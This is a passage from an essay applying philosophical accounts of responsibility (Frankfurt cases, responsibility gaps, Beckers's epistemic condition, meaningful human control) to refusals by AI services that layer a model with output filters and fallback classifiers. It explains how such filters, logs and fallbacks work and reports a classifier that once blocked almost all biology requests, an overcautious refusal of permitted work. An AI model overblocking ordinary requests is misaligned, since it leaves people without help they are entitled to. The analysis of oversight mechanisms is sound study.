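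Comparing outputs and logs too finely can also mislead. With sampling, the model may phrase the same refusal differently on two runs, and logs with timestamps never match exactly. If such differences counted as changes, every removal test would appear to find a reason. As with the flicker of freedom in Frankfurt cases, a difference in the record is useful only if it shows which process produced the result.

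What the system could have done also depends on whether "the system" means the model or the whole service, since the filter masks the model's sensitivity to danger. But the refusal has the same explanation either way. On the original run, the danger led the model to refuse and the filter let the refusal through, so the danger explains both the model's refusal and the service's.

When a classifier stops the first model before it writes anything and hands the request to a second model, the service may refuse even though the first model has not. An explanation of the service's refusal then has to include the classifier and the second model.

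### What the logs show

Logs of the model's output before filtering can show what the filter hides. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* describes a record of the model's output alongside the filter's assessment of it. AWS also keeps the original address in the record of what the filter matched, even when the reader sees only a label. In the address example, such a record would show that the model refused when the note was present and gave the address when it was absent.

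The setting that only reports detections provides a simple freezing test, because the filter takes no action, just as on the original run. If the experimenter deletes the note under this setting, the address appears on the screen. The test doesn't require access to the network, but it removes only the filter as a backup. If the model also had the privacy rule in reserve, it would still refuse, and neither the log nor the screen would show why.

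Logs are less informative about hand-offs. Anthropic lists every attempt, including those a classifier stopped, with the number of tokens each produced. But unless the developer asked for a streamed answer, the response leaves out anything the first model wrote before the block. If the classifier blocked the request before the model wrote anything, there was no text to record. An experimenter would have to run the first model without the classifier to find out what it would have done, and perhaps only Anthropic can do that.

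The reason for a refusal can also be unclear in the record. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both carry the stop reason "refusal". A separate field names the classifier's category, but it can be empty. They advise developers to check the list of attempts to see which model answered, rather than assume it was the one they requested. Inspect, a tool for testing models, records which model gave each answer and labels a classifier's refusal "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Someone using Inspect for a removal test can therefore discard pairs of runs in which different models answered.

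### When nobody could have changed the outcome

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap occurs when no agent meets this condition.

The address example has such a gap. The definition treats anything that chooses between actions as an agent, so the model and the filter can both count. The address gets out only if the model writes it and the filter allows it:

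| | Filter would block | Filter would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Withheld | Withheld |
| Model writes the address | Withheld | Disclosed |

Suppose the person asking was a paramedic and the customer needed urgent help, so withholding the address did harm. The model refused, but it could not have guaranteed disclosure, because the filter could have blocked anything it wrote. Once the model had refused, the filter had no address to release. So neither the model nor the filter is responsible for the refusal.

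*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) finds the same structure in decisions about clemency. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board decides first and refuses, it could not have guaranteed clemency, and the governor can't overrule it. The same responsibility gap arises if the governor decides first. It closes only when the first party agrees and the second refuses, because the second could then have prevented the execution. Likewise, if the model had written the address and the filter had blocked it, the filter would be responsible for withholding it.

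If the address had instead reached a dangerous former partner, too many parties would be responsible rather than too few. The model could have prevented this by refusing, and the filter by blocking the output. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion. In their example, fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, so either factory could have saved the fish and each can blame the other.

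Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a given point in a process if the agent can then guarantee either outcome. They prove that when every agent knows what has happened so far, a process has no gap if and only if every possible course of events passes through a point where someone is a dictator. They call such a process an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible either way because the dean could have settled the question.

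In the shop example, if the model writes the address, the filter becomes a dictator, meaning that it alone determines whether the address gets out. If the model refuses, there is never a dictator, because the model could guarantee that the address stayed private but not that it got out. Counting the shop's owner as an agent who chose to install the filter doesn't close this responsibility gap, since the model might have refused even without a filter. The owner could close it by giving a supervisor the final say over every request, including the power to release an address after the model had refused, but that would create a new way for the address to get out.

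When agents lack information, the definition must also require that they knew which strategy would work. Otherwise, someone who drew the wrong straw would be responsible for not drawing the other one. In that setting, Naumov and Tao show that the processes without gaps lie strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check a process for these faults when each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula describes the outcome. A process has no gap if, for every course of events with a bad outcome, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented it for every later response. This alternation of "for every" and "there is" puts the problem in the complexity class Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion is as hard as any problem in the lower class Π₂. Surprisingly,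 so is checking that a process has neither fault. Unless P equals NP, none of these checks has an efficient general method. This doesn't matter for one model and one filter, but it could for a service with dozens of components.

Frankfurt stated PAP in order to argue that it was false, but both papers attribute their principle to him, and Jiang and Naumov describe it as a definition he suggested. Under PAP, a person is responsible *only if* they could have done otherwise, so even its defenders need not accept that everyone who could have prevented an outcome is responsible for it. This doesn't affect the theorems, which concern who had which strategies. But a gap in this sense shows only that no single agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. Jones couldn't have guaranteed one either, and Frankfurt held him fully responsible.

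### Causing what would have happened anyway

Beckers avoids this result by combining his causal definition, CNESS, with a condition on what the agent believed. An agent whose action *a* caused an outcome meets this epistemic condition if, by the agent's own estimate, there was an alternative *a′* for which one of these holds:

1. The outcome was less likely under *a′* than under *a*.
2. The outcome was equally likely under both, but *a′* was less likely to cause it.

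The second clause covers outcomes that the agent could not prevent. Beckers imagines a member of a highly trained ten-person firing squad who is certain that the victim will die whether or not they shoot. If responsibility required making the death more likely, and every member had the same belief, nobody would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under the second clause, each member is responsible for choosing to cause the death when they could have held their fire.

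The first clause has priority because an agent can make an outcome more likely while making themselves less likely to cause it. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. By turning on a second switch, the assassin makes the explosion certain. Because of how the detonators are wired, this also lowers the probability that the assassin's own choice causes the explosion from 60% to 40%. The colleague leaves the first switch off and the bomb explodes. The assassin is clearly responsible, but a rule based only on the probability of causing the explosion would excuse him.

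Suppose the shop's assistant refuses to give out the address while certain that the filter would catch it. The address will stay private whatever the assistant writes. Here the refusal keeps it private, but if the assistant wrote out the address, the filter would do so. Under the second clause, the assistant is therefore responsible for withholding the address, although it could not have disclosed it. The filter is not responsible, because it did not contribute.

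Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. We take the alternative that would have made the outcome least likely. If several tie, we take the one least likely to cause it. The degree is how much that alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome, plus α times any drop in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that Beckers leaves open. In the address example, the drop in the probability of causing the outcome is always 1.

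| What the model believes | Chance the address stays private if the model writes it | Degree of responsibility for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no filter | 0 | 1 + α |
| The filter catches nine addresses in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 + α |
| The filter catches every address | 1 | α |

The degree of responsibility depends on what the agent believes about the backup, not on whether the backup exists. Jones doesn't know about Black, so Black's presence doesn't reduce his responsibility, which is the result Frankfurt would want. It is hard to find out what a language model believes. Beckers wants a definition that requires only a minimal notion of agency, but someone applying it would still need to estimate how likely the model thinks the filter is to catch an address.

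### Meaningful human control

These definitions assign responsibility for a single outcome. They don't cover whether the service as a whole responds to the reasons people have for running it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made that responsiveness central to their account of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They applied Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to whole systems of people and machines.

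Their account has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate their moral responsibility for its effects. A filter's log can help an investigator find the person who chose its settings, but it can't ensure that this person understood them.

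Whether a filter helps with tracking depends on which reasons matter. If the shop only wants to keep addresses out of chats, a reliable filter tracks that aim. If the shop wants to protect customers from danger and also help them with their orders, the filter mostly just keeps the output the same whichever reasons apply. It would hide the customer's own address from her when she checked where a parcel was going, whether or not anyone had threatened her.

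Anthropic's biology classifiers show that a filter can get better at tracking whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so the service responded in much the same way to a question about a lab result and a request for dangerous lab methods. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests. The new classifier lets many more everyday health questions through but still stops requests in areas such as virology, where beneficial and harmful work look alike. Handing these requests to a less capable model also keeps the service more responsive than a fixed refusal would, because that model can still adapt its answer to the request.

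We can judge the vehicle fallback in the same way. One that always braked in its lane would produce the same output whatever the road conditions, while one that pulled onto the shoulder when the shoulder was clear would be responding to facts about the road.

To test for tracking, an experimenter should change a reason and observe the whole service, with every filter free to act. This is the ordinary removal test, which can give the wrong result for which reason moved the model but correctly measures whether the service responds to a reason. Suppose the experimenter deletes the note about the threat and adds the customer's written permission to give her address to a courier. The model responds to the permission by writing out the address, but the filter replaces it with a refusal, so the service as a whole has not responded to the permission.
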